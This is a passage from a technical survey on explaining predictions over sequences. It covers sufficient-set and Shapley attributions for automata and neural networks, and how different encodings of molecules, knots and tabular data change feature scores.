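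Contrastive sets can instead shrink when a symbol can be replaced by a string. In one of the paper's mazes, where each symbol is a move, the smallest repair to a failed path changes moves 8, 11 and 13 if each move can only be replaced by another single move. Changing move 13 is enough if it can be replaced by a string of moves.

Fixing the length can also produce explanations that depend on where a record stops. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) explain why a record of events breaks a rule. Their features are whether each type of event happened at each step, so the absence of a delivery is also a feature. In their example, a delivery robot must charge in the step after its battery runs low. The record has two steps, and the battery is low in the second. The low battery in that step is a sufficient set by itself, because the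 record has no third step in which the robot could charge. If the record were longer, the robot might have complied.

### Finding the sets

To find one sufficient set, Cuartas Granada and colleagues start with every position held and then test each position in turn:

1. Free the position.
2. Check whether the automaton gives the same decision for every word that fits the resulting pattern.
3. If it does, leave the position free. If not, hold it again.

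For "accc", freeing position 1 would allow the accepted word "bccc", so the algorithm keeps that position fixed. Freeing positions 2 and 3 still leaves only rejected words. Freeing position 4 as well would allow the accepted word "abcd", so the algorithm keeps position 4 fixed and returns {1, 4}. If it tests the positions from right to left, it returns {1, 2}. Which sufficient set it returns therefore depends partly on the order of the tests, which is a reason to list all the sufficient sets.

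Each check is fast because the pattern is a small automaton, with one more state than the word has symbols. The algorithm can run the two automata side by side and look for a word that one accepts and the other rejects. For an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, an automaton with m states and a word of length n, the total time is at most proportional to |Σ|mn². The same bound applies to all three replacement rules and to finding one contrastive set.

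The result depends on having the automaton itself. Programmers often write a regular expression instead, a compact pattern that software can convert into an automaton, but the automaton may be far larger. If a word over a and b must have an a in the 20th place from the end, the smallest deterministic automaton has more than a million states, although the only sufficient set contains one position. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient set directly from a regular expression is PSPACE-hard when any string can replace a freed symbol, which almost certainly rules out an efficient general method.

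Every sufficient set shares a position with every contrastive set, and the algorithm uses this overlap to list all the sets. It proposes a minimal set that shares a position with every contrastive set found so far. If holding the positions in this set fixed guarantees the decision, it is a new sufficient set. Otherwise, the positions outside it contain a new contrastive set, which the algorithm extracts and adds to its list. It stops when there are no new sets to propose. It can also run with the roles of the two kinds reversed.

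### Scores from counting sufficient sets

A complete list of sufficient sets also gives each position a score, equal to the share of sets that contain it. For "accc", the scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Merging the three c's into one feature would leave one sufficient set, containing a and c, and give each a score of 1. The merged scores would not show that the third position is irrelevant.

Position can matter even when all the symbols are identical. Suppose an automaton accepts any word that contains "aaa" and rejects "bbbbbb". With the length fixed, the contrastive sets are the four runs of three neighbouring positions. The sufficient sets are {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {3, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 5} and {3, 6}, since each pair includes a position from every run. The six b's therefore score 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The middle b's score higher because they block more places where "aaa" could fit. If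 a freed b could become any string, one b could turn into "aaa", so the only sufficient set would be the whole word and every b would score 1.

This kind of score can undervalue the simplest explanation, although Cuartas Granada and colleagues call it an unbiased measure of influence. In one of their mazes, a failed path of 13 moves has eight sufficient sets. One is {13}, because every 13-move path that ends with that move fails. The other seven are pairs, five of which contain move 11. Move 11 therefore scores 0.625 and move 13 only 0.125, although move 13 is the only move that guarantees failure on its own. Readers need to see the smallest sufficient set as well as the scores.

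Counting becomes even less reliable when the features depend on each other. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe a classifier that returns the value of its last feature. In the data, that feature is 1 exactly when about half or more of the others are. With 11 features, all equal to 1, the last feature alone is sufficient. But if the analyst considers only realistic inputs, any five of the other ten are also sufficient, because they force the last feature to be 1. The only feature the classifier uses then appears in just one of 253 sufficient sets, so it would score 0.004, while each of the others would score about 0.5.

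To remedy this, Cooper and Amgoud discard a set if another set explains all the same realistic inputs and more. In this example, only the last feature remains. Text has many such dependencies, since a few words of a familiar phrase may determine the rest. Ignoring these dependencies avoids the extra sets, but the guarantee then has to cover strings that nobody would write.

### How often the full list is practical

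Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested the listing algorithm with the length fixed and a limit of ten minutes per run. One test combined 98 patterns for spotting malicious file-transfer traffic into an automaton with 30,590 states, and used inputs of 4 to 2,557 symbols. The automaton is nondeterministic (one symbol may lead to several states), and the software couldn't convert it into a deterministic one. The method still worked, although its guaranteed running time doesn't apply to such automata. Another test used 810 DNA sequences of 62 to 2,000 nucleotides, each with a known motif. In both tests, starting with a search for every position that could change the decision on its own helped.

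The mazes were harder. There were 861 grids, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50, with five failed paths each (4,305 in total), and about 1,000 problem instances reached the time limit. Across all the tests, completed runs averaged 19 to 24 seconds, depending on the version of the algorithm, but these averages exclude the hardest cases.

The main obstacle is the number of sets. If a word has k contrastive pairs with no positions in common, a sufficient set can take either position from each pair, which gives 2ᵏ sufficient sets. In one of the paper's constructions, a 26-letter word has 13 such pairs and so 8,192 sufficient sets. Sufficient sets were also numerous in a test on randomly generated patterns, where some runs on rejected words had found more than 50,000 on average when time ran out, compared with only about 540 contrastive sets.

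Fionda and colleagues had similar trouble with real records from hospitals and university administration. Across six collections, 2,369 of 3,422 runs timed out. In the completed runs, however, individual explanations were short, with a median sufficient set of four to six observations, depending on the collection. An engineer who needs one valid reason can therefore often get it, even when position scores take too long to compute.

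Neither set of experiments tested whether people understand the explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues say explicitly that they measured only computing performance.

### Shapley values over patterns

Shapley values for words also start from sets of held positions, but they replace the guarantee with an average. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, write each set as a pattern with gaps. For the word "abbaa", the pattern #b#a# holds the second and fourth letters. The value of the pattern is the model's average output over words of the same length that fit it:

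v(p) = E[ f(w′) given that w′ fits the pattern p ]

They assume the words come from a Markov chain, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. If every symbol can appear at every step, a set of positions guarantees a decision exactly when the average probability of that decision is 1. Shapley values also use all the sets for which this average is below 1.

The two approaches can give very different scores. For "accc", suppose that every letter is equally likely and independent of the others, which is the simplest Markov chain. The Shapley values for rejection are then:

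| Position | Symbol | Share of sufficient sets | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0.0094 |
| 2 | c | 0.5 | −0.0030 |
| 3 | c | 0 | −0.0035 |
| 4 | c | 0.5 | −0.0029 |

The Shapley values add up to only 0.00006 because the automaton accepts 27 of the 456,976 four-letter words. The c's have negative values because they make acceptance more likely when the first letter is free. With all three c's fixed, one of the 26 possible first letters gives the accepted word "bccc". Someone who wants to know what rules out acceptance should use the sufficient sets. The Shapley values show how each letter changes the odds, and they depend on the assumed distribution of words.

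For weighted automata, which return a number instead of a decision, Marzouk and de la Higuera avoid evaluating all 2ⁿ patterns one by one. A weighted automaton has a matrix for each symbol and computes its output by multiplying the matrices in the order of the word:

f(w) = αᵀ A_{w₁} A_{w₂} … A_{wₙ} β

Here α and β are fixed vectors. Marzouk and de la Higuera build further automata that read a pattern and a word together, one symbol at a time. This turns the sum over all patterns and words into a product of larger matrices. The method gives exact Shapley values in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the word's length and the other input sizes.

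Their averages keep the length fixed, so the method attributes nothing to length. For an automaton that accepts exactly the words of even length, every position would have a Shapley value of zero.

### Which sequence models allow exact calculation

Small changes to the model or the value function can make exact Shapley values much harder to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares conditional with marginal sampling of the missing symbols and also considers hidden Markov models, in which unseen states influence the symbols. The table adds a result for linear recurrent networks from *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025). These networks read a sequence step by step and update a memory using only linear operations.

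| Model | Distribution of words | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | Markov chain | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Weighted automaton | hidden Markov model | hard | polynomial time |
| Linear recurrent network | hidden Markov model | not covered | polynomial time |
| Recurrent network with ReLU | independent symbols | hard | hard |

"Hard" means at least NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method probably doesn't exist. ReLU, a common nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero, is enough to make the problem hard for a recurrent network. The proof uses the efficiency property. For a network that outputs 0 or 1, the Shapley values add up to its output for the given word minus the share of all words of that length that it accepts. Computing them would therefore reveal whether the network accepts any word of that length, which is already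 NP-hard to determine.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz study what makes exact Shapley values hard to compute in binarized networks, whose weights and signals can only be +1 or −1. The computation is hard even with one hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time at any depth if the width, the number of neurons in a layer, stays below a fixed limit. The running time includes a factor of Rᵂ, where W is the width and R measures how many inputs a neuron needs before it switches on. If R is 10, this factor is 1,000 for a width of 3 and 10¹⁰⁰ for a width of 100, so the result offers little help with large language models.

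Checking whether a set of positions is sufficient to guarantee the decision is also unlikely to have an efficient method. Cooper and Amgoud cite a proof that this check is coNP-complete for classifiers in general. Converting a transformer into an automaton first does not avoid the problem. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that the smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. A quantity that grows as 2 to the power 2ⁿ exceeds 10¹⁹ at n = 6. They also prove that checking whether a transformer accepts any string at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and therefore provably intractable in the worst case.

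These results don't rule out sampled Shapley values, or exact answers for particular inputs. Researchers who want sufficient sets for neural networks usually weaken the guarantee instead. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a method that drops features one at a time, like the algorithm for automata, but lets the dropped features change only within a small distance of their original values. This suits image pixels but is less useful for text, because a small change to a token's embedding usually doesn't turn it into another token's embedding.

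*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains BERT to select a sufficient set of tokens from a film review along with its prediction. The tests replace the other tokens with mask tokens or random ones. The selected sets were larger than those from Anchors, but they preserved the prediction more reliably and took much less time to compute. Passing such a test falls well short of guaranteeing that the set is sufficient. For example, the empty set is not sufficient for "accc", but it would pass all of 1,000 tests with random four-letter words about 94% of the time.

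## Objects that can be written in several ways

An automaton accepts or rejects the string itself. For many other models, the string only represents another object, such as a molecule or a knot, which can often be written as many different strings.

SMILES, the most widely used text notation for molecules, lists the atoms in the order of a walk through the molecule and usually leaves out hydrogen. Ethanol is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. A walk from the end carbon gives CCO, and a walk from the oxygen gives OCC. A walk from the middle carbon has to branch, so it gives C(O)C, with brackets around the side branch.

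If every character is a token, an attribution method returns three scores for CCO and five for C(O)C. The first score belongs to a different atom in each string. Two of the five scores for C(O)C belong to brackets, which don't represent atoms. The brackets still carry information, because removing them gives COC, which is dimethyl ether, a different molecule with the same atoms.

Deletion works badly on SMILES strings. CCO and C(O)C both represent ethanol. Deleting any one character of CCO leaves a valid molecule, either methanol or ethane, but of the five possible deletions from C(O)C, only removing the last carbon leaves a valid string. *Explainability Techniques for Chemical Language Models* (Hödl, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) likens applying SHAP to SMILES tokens to masking random letters within a word.

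### Invariant and equivariant explanations

If a model gives the same output for every way of writing an object, its explanations should agree too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) defines two kinds of agreement. Let g be a change of encoding, such as reversing a list of atoms, and let e(x) be the explanation for input x.

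- An explanation is invariant if e(g·x) = e(x), so re-encoding leaves it unchanged.
- An explanation is equivariant if e(g·x) = g·e(x), so the scores move with the parts they describe.

A list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction should be invariant, meaning it stays the same however the input is written. Feature scores should be equivariant, meaning they move with the features they belong to. If a molecule's atoms are listed in a different order, an oxygen atom should keep its score at its new position.

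To measure how close a method comes, Crabbé and van der Schaar average a similarity over the set G of all the changes:

Equiv(e, x) = average over g in G of similarity[ e(g·x), g·e(x) ]

For numerical scores, the similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The invariance measure is the same except that it compares e(g·x) with e(x).

Suppose a method scores ethanol's three non-hydrogen atoms, written CCO, as (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the only changes tested are keeping this order and reversing it. If the method scores OCC as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), each atom keeps its score and the equivariance is 1. If it returns (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) again, the scores have stayed with the positions instead of moving with the atoms. The cosine for the reversal is then 0.46, and averaging it with the 1 for the unchanged order gives an equivariance of 0.73. Invariance is the wrong test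 for feature scores because this faulty explanation would get a perfect invariance score. The cosine also ignores size, so a method that reversed the scores correctly but doubled them would still have an equivariance of 1.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that gradient and perturbation methods are equivariant for an invariant model under two conditions. Re-encoding must only reorder the numbers in the input, and the baseline must stay the same under that reordering. A baseline of zeros meets the second condition, but a randomly drawn input generally does not.

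The tests used heartbeat recordings, molecules stored as graphs, three-dimensional point clouds, film reviews treated as unordered words, and images. The feature attribution methods that failed were Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, which both use random baselines. In one example, Gradient SHAP highlighted different parts of a T-shirt after the image shifted, although the model gave exactly the same probability both times.

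They also tested explanations that ought to be invariant. Methods that use the model's loss to find influential training examples always passed. Methods that use the model's internal layers, including those that detect human concepts, passed only when the layer was invariant.

These results apply to models with the symmetry built in. When Crabbé and van der Schaar instead trained an image network on shifted copies, its predictions became almost invariant, but the equivariance of its feature scores still dropped significantly. A model's output can stay nearly constant while its gradients change a lot. Models that read SMILES are at best almost invariant, so similar predictions for CCO and OCC don't guarantee similar feature scores.

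### Matching tokens to atoms

The equivariance measure assumes that all encodings have the same size. With one score per character, CCO has three scores and C(O)C has five, so reordering cannot match them. Comparing them first requires a shared list of parts, such as the atoms.

This can be written as a table M with a row for each atom and a column for each token. Each entry is the share of the token's score that goes to the atom, so the atom scores are

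a = M × s

where s is the list of token scores. Every string has its own M. An explanation is then equivariant if all the strings for a molecule lead to the same atom scores. If every column of M adds up to 1, the total credit also stays the same.

It is obvious which columns the scores for C, C and O belong in, but not where the scores for brackets should go. Suppose a method scores the five characters of C(O)C as −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1. Ignoring the brackets leaves the oxygen's score at 0.5 but lowers the total from 0.4 to 0.2. Adding the bracket scores to the oxygen, which the brackets enclose, raises its score to 0.7. Adding them instead to the middle carbon, where the branch starts, raises that atom's score from −0.2 to 0.

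The brackets determine whether the final carbon attaches to the other carbon or to the oxygen, so none of these rules fits them. Their credit belongs to a bond. An analyst who includes bonds among the parts can give that bond the 0.2 and keep the total unchanged.

Chilingaryan, Tamoyan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, BARTSmiles, on about 1.7 billion molecules. Its tokenizer learned a vocabulary of 1,021 tokens, many of which cover several characters. They computed Integrated Gradients scores for the tokens and divided each score equally among the token's characters. On a drawing of the molecule, they then coloured each atom by its score and each double bond by the score of its "=" sign, and left out the scores of brackets.

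Suppose one token covers C(=O)O and scores 0.60. Dividing the score equally among its six characters gives each 0.10, so the three atoms get 0.30 in total, the double bond gets 0.10, and the 0.20 assigned to the brackets is lost. Dividing the score among the atoms alone would give each of them 0.20. An equal division also hides any difference between the atoms. A different string for the same molecule might split the group across two tokens and reveal such a difference.

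The pictures often matched what chemists know. When the model predicted whether a compound causes mutations, the scores usually highlighted the nitro group in compounds where that group is a known warning sign. The match was weaker for more complex structures. A match is also limited evidence about the method, since a model may rely on different features than chemists do.

In the scores for solubility in water, the first token tended to get a positive score whatever the molecule was, and no division of tokens could fix this. Chilingaryan and colleagues calculated the average score at each position and subtracted it.

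This bias matters more when a molecule has several strings. Suppose the true contributions to ethanol's solubility are −0.2 for the end carbon, −0.1 for the middle carbon and 0.6 for the oxygen, and the first token gets an extra 0.3:

| String | End carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCO | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| OCC | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| C(O)C, ignoring the brackets | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

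Each carbon appears to help in one string and harm in the others. Subtracting 0.3 from the first token's score would correct all three rows, but in practice the average score at a position also includes the real effects of the atoms that usually appear there. If most strings start with a carbon that lowers solubility, the average first score understates the bias. The corrected scores also no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

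Hödl and colleagues also draw token scores on atoms. Their method combines attention weights and gradients from all six layers of a transformer, and they show only the tokens that name atoms. For glycolic acid, written OCC(O)=O, they show five of the eight characters. The method keeps only positive values at each layer, so the picture can show that an atom mattered to the predicted solubility but not whether the atom lowered it.

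### A notation in which every string is valid

In SELFIES, a newer notation, any sequence of symbols describes a possible molecule. *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedding Strings (SELFIES) library* (Lo, Pollice and colleagues, 2023) explains that software reads the symbols one at a time, tracks how many bonds each atom can still form, and reduces or ignores anything that would exceed the limit.

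The price is that a symbol's meaning depends on the one before it. Acetic acid can be written as

[O][C][=Branch1][C][=O][=C]

This string has six symbols, but the molecule has only four atoms other than hydrogen. The symbol [=Branch1] starts a side branch, and the [C] after it gives the branch's length. So one of the string's two [C] symbols represents a carbon atom and the other represents a number. Merging them into one distinct-symbol feature would combine an atom with a branch length.

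Deleting a symbol has side effects for the same reason. Without [=Branch1], the second [C] becomes an atom. The oxygen after it then has no bond left for the last carbon, so the software ignores that carbon. The result is glycolaldehyde, which has the same atoms as acetic acid in a different arrangement. It is a valid input, but the change in the model's output isn't the contribution of a branch.

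When the SELFIES library translates between SELFIES and SMILES, it can record which input symbols produced each output symbol. This record provides much of the table M automatically. But several symbols may contribute to one atom, so the analyst still has to decide how to combine their scores.

### Using one canonical string

The simplest remedy is to allow only one string for each molecule. Chemistry software can convert CCO, OCC and C(O)C to the same canonical SMILES string before the model runs, so all three get the same explanation.

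But this only hides the model's dependence on the string. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens inside MolFormer, a transformer trained only on canonical strings, when it is given other strings for the same molecules. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal state as a small number of active signals.

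In the early layers, many of the signals that changed most tracked positions in the string. One of these weakened when the first token changed from C to N. From the sixth layer on, most of the strongly affected signals did not track position, which suggests that the disturbance spread through the model. One signal in the last layer changed strongly for every kind of altered string, and Kenneth and colleagues suggest that it may detect whether a string is canonical and valid.

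Non-canonical strings disturbed the model more than invalid ones did. The comparison is a little unfair, because visiting the atoms in a different order can rearrange the whole string, while some errors change only a character or two. The experiment also used a small artificial dataset and measured internal signals, not attribution scores. Still, the result is a reason to expect that a canonical string's scores partly reflect the order in which the software happened to visit the atoms.

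Canonical strings also make it harder to compare similar molecules. Adding one atom can make the software start the string at a different atom, which moves every token. A chemist who compares token scores before and after the change may then see differences caused by the new order. Canonical rules differ between programs, so two laboratories can use different strings for the same molecule.

### Averaging over encodings

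An analyst can instead explain several strings for a molecule and average the results. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, for any explanation method e, the average of e(g·x) over all changes g is invariant. In their experiments with heartbeat recordings and clothing images, concept explanations became steadily more consistent as the average included more shifts, and perfectly consistent once it included every shift.

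For feature scores, this formula averages the wrong things. In the solubility example, the first scores for CCO and OCC are 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5, but one belongs to a carbon and the other to the oxygen. The analyst has to return each score to its atom before averaging:

e_avg(x) = average over g in G of g⁻¹·e(g·x)

Here g⁻¹ undoes the change. This version is equivariant. For strings of unequal length, the table M does the work of g⁻¹.

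Averaging the three rows of the solubility table gives −0.1 for the end carbon, 0 for the middle carbon and 0.7 for the oxygen. Each atom now has an equal share of the bias, so the differences between atoms are correct.

This even spread depends on which strings the analyst includes. Ethanol can also be written C(C)O, another string that starts at the middle carbon. Averaging over all four strings gives that atom half of the bias. Choosing a starting atom at random and then a string that begins there would avoid this.

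Averaging has a more basic problem when the model's predictions differ between strings, because the average score explains the average prediction. Suppose a model predicts that ethanol is soluble when it is written CCO and insoluble when it is written OCC. The average score is useful only if the analyst also uses the average of the two predictions as the model's answer. For a model trained on canonical strings, most of the averaged strings are unlike its training data. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend enforcing invariance in explanations only when the model itself is invariant.

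### Scoring the parts of a graph

A molecule can also be stored as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The atoms still need numbers, but renumbering them only reorders the input, so the equivariance measure applies directly. Crabbé and van der Schaar's test on molecules used a graph network, whose output doesn't depend on the numbering.

Graph methods usually explain graph models, which doesn't help someone who already uses a language model. That analyst can instead remove atoms from the graph, have software write a canonical string for what remains, and give this string to the language model. The value function v(S) then depends only on which atoms remain, so the Shapley values are the same whichever string the analyst started with.

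Removing an atom may give the model a strange input, however. Ethanol without its middle carbon becomes methane and water, two separate molecules in one string. Removing an atom can also change the order of the atoms in the canonical string, and the removed atom's score then includes the effect of the new order.

Even a molecule's graph isn't always unique. Chemists can write benzene, a ring of six carbons, as c1ccccc1, where the lowercase letters mark the bonds as part of a shared ring system. Lo and colleagues show that translating this string to SELFIES and back produces C1=CC=CC=C1, in which single and double bonds alternate. The molecule's six ring bonds are identical, but the new string writes three of them as double bonds. An explanation that uses bonds as features could therefore score identical bonds differently.

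Large language models can read a graph as text, such as a list of atoms followed by a list of bonds. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) compared nine notations on 16 models and found that the best one depended on the task. Qwen3-4B correctly counted the hydrogen-bond donors (groups that can share a hydrogen with another molecule) 30% of the time from SMILES and 79% from CML, a notation that lists every atom and bond. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the figures were 81% and 98%. But for matching molecules to descriptions, standard chemical names were among the best notations for all 16 models.

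These results measure accuracy, but they imply a limit on what any attribution method can achieve. If a model answers correctly from CML and wrongly from SMILES, the two explanations should differ, because they explain different answers.

### Knots, whose parts can appear and disappear

Ethanol has the same atoms however a chemist writes it, but some mathematical objects have no such fixed parts. A knot, for example, is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting it.

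A knot is often written as a braid, a set of strands that cross each other, with the ends joined to form a loop. Let A be a crossing of the strands in positions 1 and 2, and let a be the opposite crossing, which undoes A. Define B and b the same way for positions 2 and 3. A sequence of these letters is called a braid word.

Inserting a letter and its inverse lengthens the word by two letters and leaves the braid unchanged, so AB and ABbB are the same braid. This creates a new problem for attribution, because no table M can match the letters of the two words. The b in ABbB can cancel the B before it or the B after it, so either B could be the original one from AB.

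In *A Neural Network Approach to Predicting and Computing Knot Invariants*, Hughes (2016) trained networks on the 2,977 knots with up to 12 crossings. Each knot had a word of at most 19 letters, drawn from 12 possible letters. Hughes encoded each of the 19 positions as 12 numbers, with a 1 for the letter in that position and zeros elsewhere. Unused positions held only zeros, so every word became 228 numbers. Another 12 inputs held known properties of the knot.

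An inserted pair near the start of a word moves all the later letters by two slots, or 24 columns, so each column has little fixed meaning, as in padded text. Hughes generated 32 words for each knot so that the networks would learn about knots instead of memorising particular words. All the words for a knot went into either the training set or the test set, so the networks couldn't score well just by recognising knots from training.

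One network predicted whether a knot is quasipositive, a yes-or-no property that no known algorithm can decide in general. It was right for 99.93% of the test words but was far less consistent on knots whose answer was unknown. For the 32 words for the knot 11n17, its predictions had a mean of 0.156 and a standard deviation of 0.369, which is what five predictions of 1 and 27 of 0 would give. All the words describe the same knot, so the network must have been wrong on at least five of them.

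Scores for the letters of one word would explain only why the network accepted or rejected that word. The network might give the opposite answer to another word for the same knot, so the scores could not explain why the knot is quasipositive.

### How the encoding shapes what a network learns

Two encodings of a braid can lead a network to learn different rules, both correct. In *Machine learning discovers invariants of braids and flat braids*, Lisitsa, Salles and Vernitski (2023) trained small networks to recognise trivial braids, those that can be completely untangled. They used braids with three strands and 12 crossings and compared two main encodings. One records the positions of each crossing, and the other records which strands cross, with 1 for the upper strand and −1 for the lower one.

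The networks with two hidden neurons had a precision of about 99% with the strand encoding and 90% with the position encoding. Their weights also formed simple patterns. In the strand encoding, the weights were roughly equal in size and alternated in sign from one crossing to the next. This pattern led Lisitsa and colleagues to prove that alternately adding and subtracting the entries of a row gives the same number for every word of the braid.

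They then trained networks with the position encoding on braids for which these alternating sums were all zero. This time the weights were roughly equal, which led to a second theorem, that the plain sum of the entries also stays the same. Both numbers must be zero for a trivial braid. The braid ABab shows how they differ:

| Encoding | Row | A | B | a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
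| Positions | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | plain sum of both rows: 0 |
| Positions | 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Strands | strand 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | alternating sum: −1 |
| Strands | strand 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | alternating sum: −1 |
| Strands | strand 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | alternating sum: 2 |

The plain sum does not detect that ABab is tangled, but the alternating sums do. An analyst who looked at only one encoding would have found one true rule and missed the other.

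This example also suggests that total scores can be compared between words even when the scores of single letters can't. In a model that computes the plain sum, each capital letter scores 1 and each small letter scores −1. Inserting Aa adds two scores that cancel, so the total stays the same even though the inserted letters have no counterparts in the shorter word.

Removing one letter is riskier because the remaining letters may not describe a braid. In the strand encoding, for example, deleting the first column of ABab leaves a sequence that starts by crossing strands 1 and 3, which aren't next to each other at that point.

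*On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (Lindsay and Ruehle, 2025) compared braid words with three other codes and with lists of points in space, using nearly 13,000 knots. In all five representations, the same knot can be written in more than one way. Braid words generally gave the most accurate predictions, but the longest had 73 letters, so the three-letter word for the trefoil, the simplest knot, needed 70 zeros of padding.

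Padding can even reveal the quantity being predicted. In the three other codes, the number of nonzero entries is a fixed multiple of the number of crossings, and the networks predicted the crossing number almost perfectly, probably by counting those entries. A feature attribution would then describe how the knot was stored more than its shape.

Lindsay and Ruehle also used the gradient for each letter to compare networks trained to predict different properties. They measured the cosine between two networks' gradients for each knot, then averaged over all the knots. The networks for mathematically related properties had similar gradients. This comparison is sound because both networks receive the same word for each knot, so it doesn't require matching letters between different words.

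The gradients are harder to interpret individually. Lindsay and Ruehle write each letter as a whole number, so the gradient describes a tiny step from that number towards a value that doesn't represent any crossing. Hughes uses 12 numbers per slot, which at least avoids implying that the letters have an order.

### Replacing the object with a list of properties

Mathematicians have defined many knot invariants, which are quantities that are the same for every way of writing a knot. A model that receives only invariants can't be affected by which word is used to write the knot. Its input is a table again, with one row for each knot and one column for each invariant.

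Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from algebraic topology, from a fixed list of geometric invariants. They then used gradients to measure how much each input mattered. The three that mattered most were the longitudinal translation and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, which describe the geometry of the space around the knot. This led them to define a new quantity from the three and prove a theorem relating it to the signature.

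Scores for individual letters could hardly have led to this result, because braid words have no shared columns over which to average the scores. The theorem also supports the explanation much more strongly than a test that removes features would, because the theorem doesn't depend on the network.

When the input features are a list of a knot's invariants, feature attribution can't show which part of the knot mattered or identify a relevant property that isn't in the list. The geometric invariants in the list exist only for hyperbolic knots, which are most but not all of the knots in the usual tables.

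The molecular counterpart is a fingerprint, a fixed-length list of numbers that record which small patterns of atoms a molecule contains. Chilingaryan and colleagues found that a fingerprint of 2,048 numbers could add information that their language model lacked. For predicting mutations, combining the two and using a different classifier raised the AUC from 0.830 to 0.869, on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 means guessing. Two molecules that contain the same patterns have the same fingerprint, so using fingerprints can make an explanation consistent by discarding a difference that mattered.

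### Encoding choices in ordinary tables

Even when the list of columns is fixed, an analyst must choose how to write the values. The three columns that Davies and colleagues found to matter describe only two quantities, because they stored the meridional translation, a complex number, in two columns. An analyst who treated it as one feature would have reported that two features mattered instead of three.

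Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that common ways of preparing tabular data, such as grouping ages into ranges or changing how race is encoded, can alter the importance that SHAP assigns to these features. Someone could use these choices to make a discriminatory model look fair.

For example, suppose a loan model adds 0.01 to its output for each year of age, and the average applicant is 35. With marginal sampling, an applicant aged 39 gets a Shapley value of 0.01 × (39 − 35) = 0.04 for age. Suppose the engineer then replaces each age with the midpoint of its decade, and the average stays at 35. The applicant's age becomes 34.5, and its Shapley value changes sign, to 0.01 × (34.5 − 35) = −0.005.

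Part of this change is real, because the model now receives less information and its output for this applicant falls by 0.045. Changing how race is encoded can alter the scores even if the output stays the same. If four columns of zeros and ones replace a single column, the method may switch off only one of them and leave an applicant with no race. As with any split feature, the four scores also may not add up to the original score.

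The apparent effect of re-encoding an object depends on the measure. Suppose re-encoding changes the scores of three features from 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.36, 0.23 and 0.06. A study that counts changed scores would find an effect on all three features, but one that compares rankings would find none because the order is the same.

Rank correlation can also hide a change in the most important feature. In a table with 20 columns, a new encoding might move age from first place to fifth and move the next four features up by one each. The rank correlation between the two lists would still be 0.98. Averaged over many applicants, the rankings would seem barely changed, but age would be missing from any report that lists only the top three features. An auditor worried about one sensitive column should therefore track that column's score and rank under each encoding.
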